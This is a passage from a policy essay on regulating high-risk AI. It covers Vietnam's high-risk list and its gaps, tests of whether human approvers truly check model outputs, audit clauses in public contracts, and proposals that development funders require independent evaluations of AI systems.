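The broad approach also leaves no time to investigate suspected faults. If the readers correctly suspect 60 of the faulty systems and wrongly suspect 10% of the 1,800 sound ones, they will have 240 systems to investigate. At 40 hours each, that would take 9,600 hours, almost five years of the office's entire reviewing time.

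Each of Vietnam's 46 entries is a type of system, so the workload for such an office depends on how many products of each type are on the market. If each type had ten, serious reviews of them all would take 18,400 hours. Exam marking could easily have more than ten. Some of the aviation entries may have none, since airports are unlikely to let software keep aircraft apart without a controller's approval soon.

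### The systems left off

The most serious objection to a short list is that nobody watches the systems outside it. A government could partly address this by keeping a short list for reviews and a much longer one for liability and for telling people when software has refused them. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Vietnam's high-risk list also determines which systems carry strict liability, under which victims can claim compensation even from a firm that followed the rules. Strict liability takes up none of the ministry's reviewing time, so a shortage of reviewers is no reason to limit it to the 46 types of system on the list.

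Vietnam's duty to report serious incidents also covers unlisted systems. BSA had asked the government to drop this duty for medium-risk systems, and the government was right to refuse. Without it, the ministry might learn of a death caused by an unlisted system only from the newspapers. Incident reports miss gradual harm, so a regulator should also reserve perhaps ten of its 50 reviews for unlisted systems that people complain about or that it picks at random.

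Other regulators can also fill some of the gaps. Draft rules from Vietnam's central bank, reported by VietnamPlus, would let customers complain about decisions based on AI and require their bank to assign a person to handle the complaint. They could help a trader whose loan is too small to be covered by Decision 33.

Lists also go out of date. Vietnam's Prime Minister can add an entry by decision, without a new law, but the first list took 146 days from published draft to signature and another 46 to take effect. A government could allow emergency entries that take effect immediately and lapse after six months unless it confirms them after a proper consultation. That would also address the software companies' fair complaint that six days was too short to comment.

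The European Commission can add uses to the EU's high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas the list already covers, and the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. The Commission must also consider every year whether the list needs amending. Its *Správa prijatá podľa článku 112 ods. 1 nariadenia (EÚ) 2024/1689* (2026), sent to the member states in May, is the Slovak version of a report on that question.

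Decision 33 has no review date. If it had one, officials would have to go through the complaints and incident reports about unlisted systems and explain why each type should stay off the list. They could also delete aviation entries under which nobody had filed anything. A fixed date would also give lobbyists time to prepare, so the government should publish every submission and the reasons for each change.

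### A person who clicks "approve"

Firms can also get off a list by reclassifying their products. Decree 142 leaves room for this because, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, it may exclude internal-use systems, office tools and some back-end processing. The authorities can require a provider to reclassify a system, but they first have to notice that it was misclassified.

The easiest way for a firm to keep a system out of scope is probably to have a person approve its decisions. The EU's exemption depends on how much the system influences the decision, but under most of Vietnam's entries a firm could argue that a person's approval is enough. An officer who approves 400 loan decisions in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to judge them independently.

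A regulator doesn't need to understand the model to test whether bank officers really check its recommendations. It could have the bank add 20 deliberately wrong recommendations to an officer's normal queue and count how many the officer stops. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays on their screens. If the officer approves 18 of the 20, the model is in effect making the decisions, and the regulator should treat it as a listed system.

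This test is better than counting how often officers overrule the model, since officers would rarely need to overrule a good one. The bank would have to cancel the planted decisions before they reached a customer, and the officers must not know on which day the test will happen.

### Conditions in public contracts

A ministry that buys a welfare system can write its requirements into the contract. The supplier might have to provide error rates for each group of applicants and let an outside auditor run the model. The ministry could hold back the last 20% of the price until the auditor has reported. The supplier accepts these terms by signing, so the ministry needs no statutory power of inspection. If Telangana had wanted an audit of its matching software, a clause like this could have given an auditor access.

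The weakness is that the buyer enforces the contract. The official who manages it usually wants the system running on time, and an auditor who finds a fault makes that official's job harder. A national audit office would be a better enforcer because it isn't responsible for the project's success. Each year it could check whether the required tests were done for a sample of contracts and publish the names of agencies that paid without them.

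Purchasing rules often serve other goals too. Vietnam's AI law gives domestic AI products priority in public procurement, VietnamPlus reports. An official choosing between a local product with no test results and a well-tested foreign one would have a legal reason to prefer the local one. The government could fix this by limiting the preference to products that have passed an independent test, which would also give local firms a commercial reason to pay for one.

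### Should development funders require evaluations?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard of the auditing organisation Eticas want development and philanthropic funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. These funders pay for many of the most important public AI systems in poorer countries, and according to Eticas, no major funder has such a condition today. Eticas has a commercial interest in such a rule, but its own record offers some evidence that funders can help auditors gain access to systems.

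The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, commissioned the published audit of the Brazilian hospital system Robot Laura. In 2020 the bank also had Eticas screen AI projects that were seeking money to expand during the pandemic, and it later adopted the screening as a permanent internal tool.

Eticas made its lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. Project teams shared code, training data and models, which Eticas attributes partly to the agency that funded them. Some of the recommended fixes required little work because the systems were still at an early stage. For example, a Ugandan project that estimates coffee yields from photographs could balance men and women in its training data and remove farmers' identities before publishing records.

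The assessors also found faults that the developers' own tests had missed. The developers of a farming advice service in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully, but they had no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to make the system misbehave) and no plan for AI-related incidents.

But GIZ's teams did not have to act on the findings. A team that followed every recommendation gained no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no better access to funding. A funder could give teams a reason to act by making the next payment depend on the fixes.

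Publication is a bigger problem. A funder's backing secured access for the child-welfare audit, but Eticas's report remains unpublished, as does its later audit of a national system for matching job seekers to vacancies. In the child-welfare audit, Eticas found that the model predicted entry into a separation programme because this was the easiest of five candidate outcomes to predict. Many children suffer serious abuses of their rights without entering such a programme, so the system could direct caseworkers away from them.

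Requiring an evaluation is therefore not enough. The funding agreement should also let the evaluator send the report to the national regulator on the day it is finished and publish it, with personal data removed, after, say, 90 days. The regulator could then add a dangerous system to its own review list without using any reviewer-hours to find it.

The funder's project staff would enforce the condition by withholding money. They may be reluctant to do so, since their employer judges them partly on projects launched and money spent. They also lose most of their power after the last payment, while the system may run for another ten years. A government that dislikes the condition can look for a funder without it, so the condition would work best if several large funders adopted it together.

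Governments could apply the same rule to the AI projects they fund. Brazil's national AI plan commits about US$4.25 billion through 2028, of which about US$21 million, or less than 0.5%, is for oversight and governance. Setting aside 1% of each project's budget for independent evaluation would provide about twice as much.

None of this applies to a private lender that uses its own money. But development banks also lend to commercial banks to fund loans to small businesses, and they could require those banks to test their scoring models on the intended borrowers, including market traders.
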